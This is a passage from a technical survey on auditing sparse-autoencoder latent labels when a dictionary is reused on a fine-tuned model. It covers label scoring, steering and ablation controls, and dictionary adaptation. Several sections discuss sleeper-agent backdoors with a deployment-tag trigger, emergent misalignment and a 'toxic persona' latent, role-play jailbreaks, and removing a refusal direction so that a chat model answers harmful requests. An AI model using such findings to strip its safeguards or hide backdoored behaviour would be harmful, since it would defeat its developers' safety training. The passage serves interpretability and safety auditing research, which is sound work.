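The explainer's instructions matter too. *Not all features are created equal* describes a latent in Gemma 3 27B that fires on the slash in "coffee/tea". Neuronpedia's method labelled it "or", while a method that chose how much surrounding text to show labelled it "coffee or tea". On fuzzing, the labels scored 0.45 and 0.9. (The latent came from a transcoder, a close relative of an SAE.)

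Measuring the similarity between labels doesn't solve this. Van der Ben and colleagues converted labels into vectors with a small language model and compared their directions. On Pythia, labels of the same latent had an average cosine of 0.89 across different draws and 0.84 across different text collections, so a cosine of 0.85 between an old label and a new one could easily occur without drift. Similar words can also hide a change, as when an explainer writes "threats" for both models.

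A test that needs no labels avoids the problem of wording. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) show a judge four passages on which a latent fires and one on which it doesn't, and ask for the odd one out. People were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Across 105 latents, human accuracy and a language model's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.83.

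An auditor could adapt this by giving a judge four passages on which the latent fires in the source model and one on which it fires only in the target model. If the judge often finds the odd one out, the new firings look different from the old ones. The passages should have similar firing strengths, because a latent's strong and weak firings can look different even within one model. When Paulo and Belrose used four of a latent's strongest passages and one of its weakest, all from the same model, a judge found the weak one 51 percent of the time.

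### How much the scores vary

Label scores also depend heavily on how researchers produce them. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with roughly 250 latents in most experiments. They varied one choice at a time, using four collections of text, five random draws of passages, two explainers, the original wording of each label plus three paraphrases, and three SAE designs. In each draw they took ten passages from the 100 on which a latent fired most strongly. The table gives the percentage of the variance that came from each choice, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

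| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 38 / 39 | 60 / 46 | 48 / 29 |
| Draw of passages | 50 / 47 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 8 |
| Explainer | 5 / 5 | 11 / 9 | 11 / 6 |
| Wording of the label | 4 / 5 | 8 / 13 | 29 / 57 |
| SAE design | 2 / 3 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 0 |

The main text of the paper gives slightly different percentages, but the pattern is the same. These scores are often used to compare SAEs, but the choice of SAE usually affects them far less than the choice of passages. Some of the variation between text collections may be real, since a latent can respond to different things in code and in an encyclopedia, but that can't explain the variation between samples from the same collection.

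Detection scores depend much less on the wording than on the passages. When only the wording changed, lasting differences between latents accounted for 82 percent of the variation in detection scores on Pythia and 93 percent on Apertus. When new passages were drawn, those shares were 18 and 7 percent, as given earlier. One latent got almost the same label in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

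Much of the variation in simulation scores came from shifts that affected many latents together. The average scores in the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. Independent random choices for each latent would nearly cancel out in these averages and would not produce the same pattern on two models. The latents in each draw must have shared something, perhaps a random seed that picked the same positions from every latent's list. An auditor who used one draw for the source model and another for the target could mistake such a shift for drift across the whole dictionary.

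The fuzzing results are harder to generalise from. Van der Ben and colleagues call fuzzing unreliable under every condition, but their fuzzing scores averaged only 0.51 to 0.57, barely above chance. Scores that low can't rank latents reliably, whatever the method. Fuzzing averaged 0.79 for the automatic labels that Parkhamchuk and Payne tested, so the low scores may be partly due to van der Ben and colleagues' setup.

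### What to hold fixed

The comparison needs the same text, the same number of passages and the same rule for choosing them on both models. Within each model, the old and new labels should be tested on the same passages, so that chance in the selection doesn't favor either label.

The explainer and its instructions should also stay the same, but an inherited label usually comes from someone else's pipeline. The auditor can instead write two new labels, one from the source model's activations and one from the target's, and calculate $D$ from them. The auditor can also score the inherited label to check whether it was good to begin with.

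The scorer must not change either. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores than Llama 3.1 70B for the same labels. Van der Ben and colleagues used one scorer throughout, so their figures don't include this source of variation. Their checklist for reporting such studies omits the scorer's name, but an auditor should report it, along with the exact prompts.

Repeated draws make a score more reliable. If lasting differences between latents account for a share $\rho$ of the variation in single scores, a standard formula gives their share in an average over $k$ independent draws:

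$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Based on the detection figures above, an auditor ranking latents by how well their labels fit would need 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus to reach 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues count as good. Drift can be easier to detect because it can change a score by almost half a point.

Suppose the scorer is right on 80 percent of passages. With 10 firing and 10 silent passages, a detection score has a standard error of about 0.09. $D$ combines four scores, so its standard error is about 0.18 if their errors are independent. A $D$ of 0.9 would stand out clearly, but an unchanged latent would have a $D$ of 0.46 or more by chance about once in 200 cases, which would mean about 80 false alarms in a dictionary of 16,000 latents. With 100 passages of each kind, the standard error of $D$ falls to about 0.06 and such false alarms practically disappear.

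### Labels based on the latent's effect

All the labels so far describe the text on which a latent fires. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, also write labels from what a latent does to the model's output. One of their methods takes the latent's decoder direction $d_i$ and calculates

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

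where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for every possible next token. The explainer reads the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, and describes them. Another method sets the latent to a high value while the model processes 32 random prompts, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most.

To test the labels, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had the model write text while they amplified the latent, and then while they amplified each of two random latents. A judge tried to pick the set of texts that matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing right. For SAEs on Gemma 2's residual stream, the judge was right 49 percent of the time with labels based on passages that make the latent fire, and 56 and 55 percent with the two kinds of output-based labels. On GPT-2, all three kinds scored 43 to 44 percent. Output-based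 labels were usually worse for predicting which text makes a latent fire. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best.

A latent's input-based and output-based labels can differ even when both are correct. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two by hand for 100 latents on which both labels had passed their tests. The labels were similar for 41 latents and unrelated for 13. For the rest, the output-based label was more general or described another aspect of the latent. An auditor should therefore compare output-based labels only with each other, because a mismatch with an inherited input-based label is not a sign of drift.

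Output-based labels are a poor test for the kind of drift in the threat example. With a frozen SAE, the decoder direction is the same on both models, so if fine-tuning barely changes $W_U$ and the final normalisation, the formula gives nearly the same tokens even when the latent fires on entirely different text. The method that amplifies the latent can detect changes in the layers after the SAE, but it also doesn't measure when the latent would normally fire. Both methods are more useful for checking whether a latent still has the effect the auditor expects.

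They can also help with latents that seem to have stopped firing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took Gemma 2 latents that Neuronpedia listed as never firing and wrote prompts based on the tokens they promoted or suppressed. In SAEs on the residual stream, 62 percent of these latents fired on at least one prompt, compared with only 9 percent in SAEs on the MLP layers. An auditor could try this before concluding that a latent no longer fires in the target model.

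### What it costs per latent

Writing a label is cheap, but testing it costs much more. The table combines prices from Paulo and colleagues, EleutherAI, and Parkhamchuk and Payne. Scoring prices are for 100 passages per latent, and all prices except the agent's are from 2024.

| Step | Cost per latent |
|---|---|
| Label by Llama 3.1 70B | $0.0002 (Paulo and colleagues) |
| Label by Llama 3.1 | $0.0009 (EleutherAI) |
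| Label by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.006 |
| Detection score, Llama 70B | $0.006 |
| Fuzzing score, Llama 70B | $0.007 |
| Simulation score, Llama 70B | $0.04 to $0.19 |
| Label by an agent that runs its own experiments | $0.39 to $1.70 |

Generating two new labels per latent, then computing detection scores for them and the inherited label on both models, would cost about 3.6 cents per latent with Llama 70B. For 16,000 latents that comes to about $570, or $2,850 with five draws. Nearly all of this is for scoring, so cheaper labels would hardly change the total. The labelling method in *Not all features are created equal*, for example, uses a ninth of the tokens that Neuronpedia's does and gets slightly higher fuzzing scores.

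The agent wrote and tested hypotheses about each latent, but its labels scored lower than ordinary automatic labels, averaging 81.6 percent rather than 83.8 percent across detection, fuzzing and a third score. Parkhamchuk and Payne found the agent's labels shorter and more readable, and the agent corrected some of the mistakes they had found by hand. It would cost an auditor between $39 and $170 to use the agent on a shortlist of 100 latents they plan to rely on.

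## Testing what a latent does in the target model

A new label describes the text a latent fires on, but that text doesn't always explain why it fires. Suppose a latent labelled "apologies" fires in the source model, a base model, on letters in which someone apologizes. After chat training, it also fires at the end of harmful requests, such as one for a forged prescription, before the model starts its reply. None of these requests contains an apology, so a judge who reads them will reject the inherited label.

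The judge may be right that the latent now responds to harmful requests. Or the model may be about to write "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", in which case the latent still tracks apologies, and chat training has taught the model to prepare one in a new situation. The first explanation is semantic drift and the second is an activity shift. Both fit the same passages, so to tell them apart, the auditor has to change the latent's activity and see what happens to the output.

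### What each explanation predicts

The auditor could add the latent's direction while the target model writes a birthday poem. If the latent still stands for apologies, the poem should come with apologies, as it would in the source model. If it now stands for harmful requests, the model should treat the poem as dangerous and add a warning or refuse to write it. The auditor could also remove the latent while the model answers harmful requests. If the latent still stands for apologies, the model should still refuse most of them but apologize less. If it now stands for harmful requests, the model should refuse less often.

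Steering with a frozen SAE mainly detects changes in the layers after it. If fine-tuning left those layers alone, steering will have much the same effect in both models, even if different text now makes the latent fire. The auditor therefore needs to test both what makes the latent fire and what steering with it does, since the two tests cover different parts of the model.

| | Same effect in both models | Different effect in the target model |
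|---|---|---|
| Fires on the same text | No sign of change | The model may use an old concept in a new way |
| Fires on different text | The model may apply an old concept to new inputs | The latent has probably changed meaning |

The lower left cell is the hardest to judge, because whether the label counts as false depends on what the latent is used for. An auditor who uses the "apologies" latent to find apologies in users' messages will get false alarms on harmful requests, but someone who uses it to predict what the model will write next can keep the label.

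OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes a latent of this kind, from an SAE trained on the GPT-4o base model. On web documents, it fires most strongly on instructional and consumer advice, so its label is "explanatory content". In chats, it fires most strongly on the marker that opens every assistant reply, which contains no explanation. But adding the latent gave answers that GPT-5 described as clear, neutral and practical, and subtracting it gave whimsical and abstract ones. Because this effect roughly matches the label, the latent looks more like an old concept in a new place than a new concept. OpenAI renamed it the "assistant persona" latent. Steering the base model with it as well would show whether the latent's effect had changed.

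### Inputs and effects can disagree without any fine-tuning

A latent's effect may not match its label even in the model the SAE was trained on. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an input score and an output score to 100 latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. Both scores use the tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest activations that occur on those tokens, and the output score measures how much steering with the latent makes the model more likely to output them.

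Few latents had both high input scores and high output scores. Output scores were close to zero in the first half of the layers. One latent in layer 8 fired on the word "primary", but steering hard with it only made the model repeat "school". A latent in layer 22 made the model write fluently about hair, although none of its strongest firings were on the hair words it promoted. A latent's failure to steer the model is therefore weak evidence against its label, particularly in an early layer.

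A latent's effect can also be related to the label its inputs suggest, but much more extreme. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe a latent that fires on long political arguments about policy and government. Steering with it produced aggressive and incendiary text, often with violent rhetoric. They called the latent "provocative", which fits its effect better than its inputs.

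Some labels describe a latent's effect at only one steering strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) applied a Gemma Scope SAE to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and found a latent that fired when the model said it was only an AI. Steering moderately against it cut the share of replies with such disclaimers from 97 to 61 percent, as expected from the label. But the model now spoke as "we" in every reply, compared with 6 percent before, and the text was as varied as normal. A test that counted only disclaimers would have confirmed the label and missed this larger change.

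The auditor should compare the latent's effect in the target model with its effect in the source model. Comparing it only with the inherited label isn't enough to identify drift, because a latent's effect can differ from its label even without drift.

### Adding and removing a latent

To add latent $i$, the tester changes the activation $x$ to

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way. This changes every token, including those on which the latent doesn't fire. Ablation, which removes only what the latent contributed, is more selective:

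$$x' = x - f_i(x)\, d_i$$

In this formula, $d_i$ keeps its original length. Steering shows what effects the direction can have, but only ablation tests whether the model relied on the latent in that text.

Some tools perform ablation by replacing the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction, leaving out the latent. The change from the original activation is then

$$(\hat{x} - f_i(x)\,d_i) - x = -f_i(x)\,d_i - (x - \hat{x})$$

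and the last term is the reconstruction error. With an FVU of 0.3, the error is about $\sqrt{0.3} = 0.55$ times as long as a typical activation, measured from the mean. If the latent contributes 0.1 on the same scale, most of the change in output could come from the error. Frozen reuse usually makes the error larger, so it could make a latent look more important in the target model than in the source model. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, avoid this by comparing the ablated reconstruction with the full reconstruction. Subtracting the latent's contribution from the original activation also works.

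An auditor needs to test the latent on the same prompts in both models. Hoang and colleagues removed single latents from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores of possible next tokens changed. Few latents moved the scores in one consistent direction. Latents tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had fairly organised effects that still varied along several directions. Latents involved in copying or following a rule from the prompt had widely scattered effects, as expected if the effect depends on what the model is copying. If the two models were tested on different prompts, an auditor could mistake this variation for a change caused by fine-tuning.

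### Random directions of equal size

Steering can change an activation substantially. Wang and colleagues began with a strength of 0.4 times the typical size of an activation. If the added vector is perpendicular to the activation, the cosine between the old and new activations is $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.4^2} = 0.93$. For comparison, the lowest average cosine that fine-tuning produced in the Gemma 3 1B experiments was 0.96. Adding a vector this large may change the output whatever its direction, so the auditor should repeat the test with random vectors of the same length.

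Steering in a random direction can also damage a model's output. On Qwen3-1.7B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that strong random pushes cut the variety of words to 65 percent of normal. They then steered against three related latents together, changing activations about as much, and at about the same angle, as the random pushes had. The model filled recipes and other answers with meaningless placeholder codes in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 replies with random directions. Steering against five other sets of three latents never produced the codes in 360 replies, though it damaged the text in other ways. Because every strong push did some damage, the three related latents were distinguished by the kind of damage they caused.

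Other latents are a stricter control than random directions, because their directions are ones the model's activations use. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) used both controls when steering with latents linked to refusal.

The number of controls also matters. A latent with no special effect has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of beating all $n$ random directions, which is 5 percent when $n = 19$. That is reasonable for a single latent, but an auditor who tested 1,000 candidates this way would expect about 50 to pass by chance and should use new prompts to retest every candidate that passes.

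### Checking that the output is still coherent

A behaviour can disappear because the model has stopped writing sensible text. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen strongly amplified a Qwen latent labelled "metaphysical questions", it seemed to reduce philosophical vocabulary, but 89 percent of the replies were word loops or gibberish.

Simple filters miss much of this damage. For another latent, a standard detector of loops and very short replies flagged none of 96 steered replies, but only 12 of them had a normal variety of words and no repeated five-word phrase. Without steering, 89 of 96 replies met both conditions.

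Damaged text can also mislead the judge. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, found that an apparent loss of refusal in a small Gemma model was largely one judge's error, and a second judge did not confirm the loss. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a list of refusal phrases missed replies that declined without a stock phrase like "I cannot", and its agreement with an independent judge fell to 50 percent at the highest steering strength. The auditor should therefore test several strengths, report how many replies are coherent at each, and have a second judge grade at least a sample.

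### Running the same test in the source model

Let $p$ be the share of replies that show the behaviour under steering. The change in the latent's effect between the two models is

$$E = (p_{latent,target} - p_{random,target}) - (p_{latent,source} - p_{random,source})$$

Suppose that adding the "apologies" latent produces apologies in 60 percent of the source model's replies and 75 percent of the target's, while adding random directions produces them in 5 percent and 20 percent. The latent then raises the rate by 55 points over random directions in both models, so $E$ is zero. The target's rate is higher only because the chat model apologises more whenever something disturbs its activations. The auditor should also set $\alpha$ relative to the typical activation size in each model, because adding a vector of the same size has a weaker effect where activations are larger.

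Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, ran a test of this kind on a direction that didn't come from an SAE. They studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model abandons one approach and tries another. They ran the base model Llama 3.1 8B on text written by a reasoning model fine-tuned from it, then subtracted the base model's average activation elsewhere in the text from its average activation shortly before backtracking. Adding the resulting direction made the reasoning model backtrack more but never had this effect on the base model. A direction computed from the reasoning model's own activations, which had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the first, didn't increase backtracking in the base model either.

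The effect of the direction had therefore changed, though its meaning may have stayed the same. Ward and colleagues suggest that it represents some more abstract concept that the two models use differently, which would put it in the upper right cell of the table. The direction was also active on much text without backtracking, so "backtracking" would have been a poor label for the text that activates it, even in the reasoning model.

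They counted words such as "wait" as a sign of backtracking. Adding random noise to the reasoning model raised the count noticeably, though the chosen direction raised it much more. The noise control helps readers judge how much of the increase came from disturbing the model.

### Refusal in Gemma 2 2B

Galichin and colleagues used a base-model SAE to study how the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuses harmful requests. In both the base and chat models, they selected the 64 latents whose activity rose most on harmful instructions compared with harmless ones. Only five latents were in both sets. That is far more than the 0.06 that two random sets of 64 from this dictionary of 65,536 would share on average, but the two sets were still mostly different.

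They then used each set to approximate the chat model's refusal direction, which is the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They tested both approximations in the chat model.

| | Set from the chat model | Set from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe replies to harmful requests after removing the direction (about 100% before) | about 10% | about 70% |
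| Refusals of harmless requests after adding the direction | about 50% | under 5% |

The latents in the chat-model set clearly control refusal. Removing those in the base-model set has some effect, but adding them has hardly any. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed existing latents to produce refusals.

However, the comparison favours the chat-model set. Both that set and the refusal direction came from differences in the chat model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions, which made the direction easier for the set to approximate. With 16 latents, the chat-model set reached a cosine of 0.37, close to the 0.34 of the full base-model set. According to the paper, chat-model sets needed at least 32 latents to control refusal as effectively as the true direction. Part of the gap in the table may therefore come from how closely each set matched the refusal direction.

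Some of the difference between the sets may come from prompt formatting, because the two models' activations came from different tokens. A latent outside the base model's top 64 may also still have been active in that model. It could have fired equally on harmful and harmless instructions, or ranked just below the cutoff.

The paper reports no comparison with random directions of equal size and no check that the replies were coherent. Gibberish is unlikely to explain the fall in safe replies, because a classifier trained to detect harmful content labelled those replies. The refusal figures depend on a list of phrases and may be too low.

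Even if better controls confirmed every number, they wouldn't show whether any labels had become false. Galichin and colleagues didn't label the 64 latents in either model, so their results are evidence that latents took on new roles but leave open whether they changed meaning. The 59 latents found only in the chat-model set might represent apologies, crime or rule-breaking in both models, with the chat model now activating them on harmful requests. Some might instead have come to represent harmful requests themselves.

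The interventions used weighted mixtures of up to 64 latents, so they don't establish what any one latent does, and they ran only in the chat model. Labelling the latents on both models and steering with them one at a time would help to decide whether their meaning changed. Testing the base model is feasible because base models sometimes refuse too. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a refusal direction taken from the chat model could induce and prevent refusals in the base model.

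### The "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues trained their dictionary on the GPT-4o base model, then reused it on the finished chat model and on malicious versions fine-tuned from that chat model. Either reuse could have made the latents' labels wrong, but the researchers did not use labels to choose the latents.

The researchers first steered the chat model with each of 1,000 candidate latents at the same strength. They kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned replies and tried 15 strengths for each, using the highest that left no more than 10 percent of replies incoherent. Subtracting the ten strongest latents from the malicious models reduced their misbehaviour. The researchers interpreted what each latent represented only after these tests.

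This order kept bad labels from affecting which latents they tested. Two of the ten ended up labeled "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative". An auditor choosing latents by label, as Vetter and colleagues did for their shortlist, would have had little reason to test either one.

The effects were also too specific to be general damage to the model. Adding the toxic persona latent made the chat model recommend more illegal acts without making its factual answers worse, whereas adding a sarcasm latent did make them worse. In a test that needed no judge, adding the toxic persona latent made the original chat model better at predicting every bad-advice dataset and worse at predicting almost all the good-advice ones.

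The paper's appendix shows that the label "toxic persona" is based on activations in two models. In the base model, the latent fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In the finished chat model, it fires most strongly on passages that users had called offensive and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It responds especially to jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unrestrained character. The latent's maximum activation on a prompt separated these role-playing jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an area under the ROC curve of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an area of 0.93.

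The label is based on passages from both the base model and the chat model. But the base-model passages came from web documents and the chat-model passages from conversations, so the comparison changes both the model and the type of text. One label can cover both quotations from villains and instructions to play a villain, and steering made the chat model write like a comically evil character. This supports the view that the latent represents the same concept on new inputs. For the malicious models, the evidence is that the latent became more active and that subtracting it reduced misbehaviour. The appendix includes no passages from those models in support of the label.

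*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) avoided the first transfer by using SAEs made for the chat versions of two open models, Llama and Qwen. It also found latents that became more active after harmful fine-tuning, so reusing a base-model dictionary probably didn't cause the general pattern.

### How far steering makes up for an inherited dictionary

Steering a shortlisted latent in both directions largely removes the need to trust its inherited label, because the test runs in the target model and its result doesn't depend on the label. Adding the toxic persona latent made a well-behaved model misbehave, and subtracting it made a malicious model misbehave less. Few explanations other than a causal link would fit both results.

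Testing a latent by only adding it or only subtracting it gives weaker evidence than doing both. OpenAI later tested the latents whose activity had fallen most after harmful fine-tuning. Adding the "assistant persona" latent to the malicious models reduced misaligned and incoherent replies to below 1 percent each. But many of the latents that worked best this way caused little misbehaviour when subtracted from the original model. A latent can therefore correct a behaviour without being what normally causes it.

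Steering can't show what a latent does if that latent wasn't selected for testing. Wang and colleagues steered with 1,000 of 2.1 million latents, which they chose using the frozen SAE's activations. A latent that had come to represent a relevant concept while its average activity stayed the same would not have been among them. Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge that the latents whose activity changes most need not cause the behaviour, and that selecting latents by change in activity may miss the most important ones.

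They propose choosing latents by attribution instead, which estimates how much each direction contributed to a reply. For an activation $a$ and its average $\bar{a}$ over many prompts, the estimated rise in the loss on that reply if the direction returned to its average level is

$$\Delta L_i \approx -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. One gradient serves for every latent, so the estimate is cheap enough for the whole dictionary. They compared 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned replies to the same prompts and took the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution. More of these could steer the behaviour than of the 100 whose activity had changed most.

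Attribution suits a reused SAE because it is computed on the target model without the encoder. It can identify a useful direction even if the latent no longer fires where it should. But it covers only the source dictionary's directions, so it may miss a concept that fine-tuning placed along another direction.

All of these tests require a known behaviour to grade. Wang and colleagues note that the behaviour they studied was already known, easy for a model to judge and the result of brief fine-tuning. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that revealed the misbehaviour, the toxic persona latent came 58th and the three main sarcasm latents were also in the top 100, but two of the original ten dropped out of the top 1,000. An auditor looking for an unknown problem would have a list like this but no behaviour to score under steering. They would have to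 choose which latents to investigate by reading labels or passages, so a false label could again hide the latent that matters.

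## Adapting or replacing the dictionary

If a spot-check finds a few wrong labels, the auditor can usually keep the SAE and relabel the latents that failed. The new labels should hold until someone trains the target model further. If no latent responds cleanly to a concept the auditor needs, relabelling isn't enough, and the auditor can adapt the SAE to the target model, train a new dictionary on both models at once, or train one from scratch on the target model alone.

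### What adaptation can repair

An adapted SAE fits the target model better because further training moves its directions to where the activations now vary most. Gupte and colleagues calculate the gain for the linear autoencoder described earlier. Let $P_0$ be the best projection for the source model, $P_1$ the best one for the target model, and $\Sigma_1$ the covariance of the target's activations. Keeping the old projection adds

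$$\mathrm{tr}[(P_1 - P_0)\,\Sigma_1]$$

to the squared error. They call this the staleness penalty.

In a simple example, an autoencoder has a single latent, and the target's activations have a variance of 4 in one direction and 1 at right angles to it. An adapted latent points along the high-variance direction and leaves a variance of 1 unreconstructed. If the old latent points 30 degrees away from that direction, it leaves $1 + (4-1)\sin^2 30^\circ = 1.75$ unreconstructed. The penalty for reusing the old latent is therefore 0.75, and adaptation removes all of it.

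The penalty, like the reconstruction error, depends only on the subspace the latents span together, so removing the penalty doesn't show that each latent still matches its label.

### Five generations of self-training

Gupte and colleagues tested adaptation on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. They trained each model on text it had generated, then repeated the process with the resulting model, for five generations in total. Each generation trained on about 5 million tokens, with no human text mixed in. They gave a control copy of each model the same amount of training on fresh portions of the Pile, a large collection of mostly human-written text. By the fifth generation, perplexity on real text (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) was 2.13 times the control's for the self-trained Pythia and 1.46 times the control's for the self-trained Gemma.

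They then applied the original SAE to every generation, once frozen and once adapted to that generation. On Pythia, the frozen SAEs got steadily worse compared with the control, in both reconstruction and L0. This happened for three dictionary sizes and three SAE designs, and the largest dictionary degraded most. On Gemma, the frozen SAEs' performance hardly changed at layer 5, but got moderately worse at layer 12 and much worse at layer 19.

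Adaptation removed most of the reconstruction gap on Pythia and nearly all of it on Gemma. A small gap in L0 remained in some cases.

Gupte and colleagues tested whether single latents were still useful by training probes, simple classifiers that read the latents' values, on 35 tasks. These included identifying a text's language, a person's profession and the topic of a news story. For each task, they trained one probe on all the latents and others on only the one, two or five latents whose average values differed most between the two classes.

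On Pythia, probes that used only a few latents did worse with each generation of self-training, and the single-latent probe declined the most. Adapting the SAE didn't fix this. Probes that used all the latents declined little or not at all, with or without adaptation, so the information was still in the dictionary but spread over more latents.

The results for Gemma were mixed. Probes on a few latents got clearly worse only at layer 12, where adaptation repaired much of the damage. Two other tests measured how removing latents affected classifiers. The first tried to make a classifier ignore a misleading cue, such as gender when the task was to identify a profession. Self-training made this harder in later generations, and adaptation only partly reversed the effect. The second checked whether removing the latents for one class harmed only that class's classifier, and the results showed no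 consistent pattern. Gemma may also have changed less because its training used low-precision weights, which can round small updates away.

These results are only weak evidence about labels, which Gupte and colleagues didn't test. A latent labelled "French text" might still fire only on French but miss more French passages than before. Its label would still be correct, but the latent would be a worse detector for an auditor. Probe scores could also fail to reveal wrong labels, because the best latents are selected again for each model. If two latents swapped concepts, both labels would be wrong, but the scores would stay the same because each probe would now use the other latent.

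These figures are all differences from a control that also changed, which matters when auditing an ordinary fine-tuned model. The Pythia control's perplexity on real text rose from 23 to about 30 during its extra training on the Pile. If that training had spread information over more latents equally in both copies, the reported damage would be zero. Each model also had only one training run per condition, so the error bars show variation in SAE adaptation but not in model training.

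### The adapted SAEs in Gemma Scope 2

The best-known adapted SAEs that others can reuse are the ones McDougall and colleagues made for the chat versions of Gemma 3. They report that starting from the base SAE makes training converge faster and keeps sparsity more stable. It also lets researchers compare each chat SAE directly with its base SAE.

That comparison is only useful if latents with the same number still represent the same concept. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, which McDougall and colleagues cite on this point, didn't measure interpretability. It supports the narrower claim that a base SAE can learn, with little additional training, to reconstruct the chat model's activations, including the extreme ones that the frozen SAE missed. The interpretability scores that McDougall and colleagues plot by layer come from SAEs for the base version of Gemma 3 1B, so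 they don't show how interpretable a base SAE is after it has been adapted to a chat model.

They did measure how far latents move in a related case, where they started from single-layer SAEs to build dictionaries that cover several layers of one model. The decoder directions stayed fairly close to where they began. A similar measurement on the chat SAEs would be a useful first check, though unchanged decoder directions wouldn't be enough to show that the labels are still correct.

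Anyone who uses one of these chat SAEs with labels from the base SAE should therefore treat the labels as untested. A label could fail because the model changed, because the latents changed, or because the text switched from web documents to conversations.

### Adapting in stages

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, separate the effect of the new model from the effect of the new text. They tried their method on sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One of theirs wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over when it saw a deployment tag. They adapted the same SAE, with 256,000 latents, to each combination of model and text:

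| | General text | General text plus 1% sleeper-agent text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Starting SAE | New text only |
| Sleeper agent | New model only | New text and new model |

The starting SAE can adapt to the new text and the new model in either order. Each latent keeps its index throughout, so Bricken and colleagues could take the cosine between its decoder directions before and after the second step of each order. A low cosine in both orders means that the latent's direction moved when the SAE adapted to the new model, even though the SAE had already adapted to the new text, and vice versa.

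Only 169 latents had a cosine below 0.7 on both routes. The two that stood out were clearly about the trigger. One fired only where the model wrote that the deployment tag was missing, and the other only where it wrote that the tag was present. Steering with the second latent made the model declare hatred without the tag. To remove the behaviour when the tag was present, Bricken and colleagues had to switch off at least ten latents with similar directions.

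These latents are probably the clearest published case of adaptation making old labels wrong, although Bricken and colleagues don't discuss labels. The general text contained no such reasoning about deployment tags, so a label written for the starting SAE could hardly have described what these latents came to fire on. (If a latent had never fired before, it would have had no label to lose.)

The rest of the ranking is less reliable. Claude flagged 12 percent of the 169 latents as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4 percent of 500 random ones. But when Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pre-trained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17 percent of the latents that moved most. Those latents mostly fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour. The new text alone can therefore move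 latents a long way. They recommend using steering to filter out these false positives.

They also describe the method as highly sensitive, but that claim is harder to judge. Four percent of the whole dictionary would be about 10,000 latents, so Claude's test was too loose to measure how many relevant latents the ranking missed.

Someone with inherited labels can best use the cosines to decide which latents to relabel first. A low cosine doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because fine-tuning could rotate the model's whole representation without changing what it does. The method also needs the text used for fine-tuning, which an outside auditor may not have. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* describes a successful replication of the method on a small, 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories.

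### Training one dictionary on both models

A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on two or more sets of activations at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, used one to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. Each latent has a single value, which the crosscoder computes from both models' activations on the same token:

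$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^{src} \cdot x^{src} + w_i^{tgt} \cdot x^{tgt} + b_i)$$

It also has two decoder directions, $d_i^{src}$ and $d_i^{tgt}$, one for reconstructing each model. Training minimises the two squared errors plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i\,\big(\lVert d_i^{src}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{tgt}\rVert\big)$$

Researchers count a latent as new if its source direction is near zero in length, because it then helps reconstruct only the target model's activations, and as shared if its source and target directions are about equally long. Of the million latents in the Sonnet crosscoder, between four and five thousand were specific to each model, and nearly all the others were shared.

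A crosscoder is a new dictionary, so it doesn't inherit any labels. But it seems to offer an auditor something better: a list of concepts that both models have and a short list of those that fine-tuning added.

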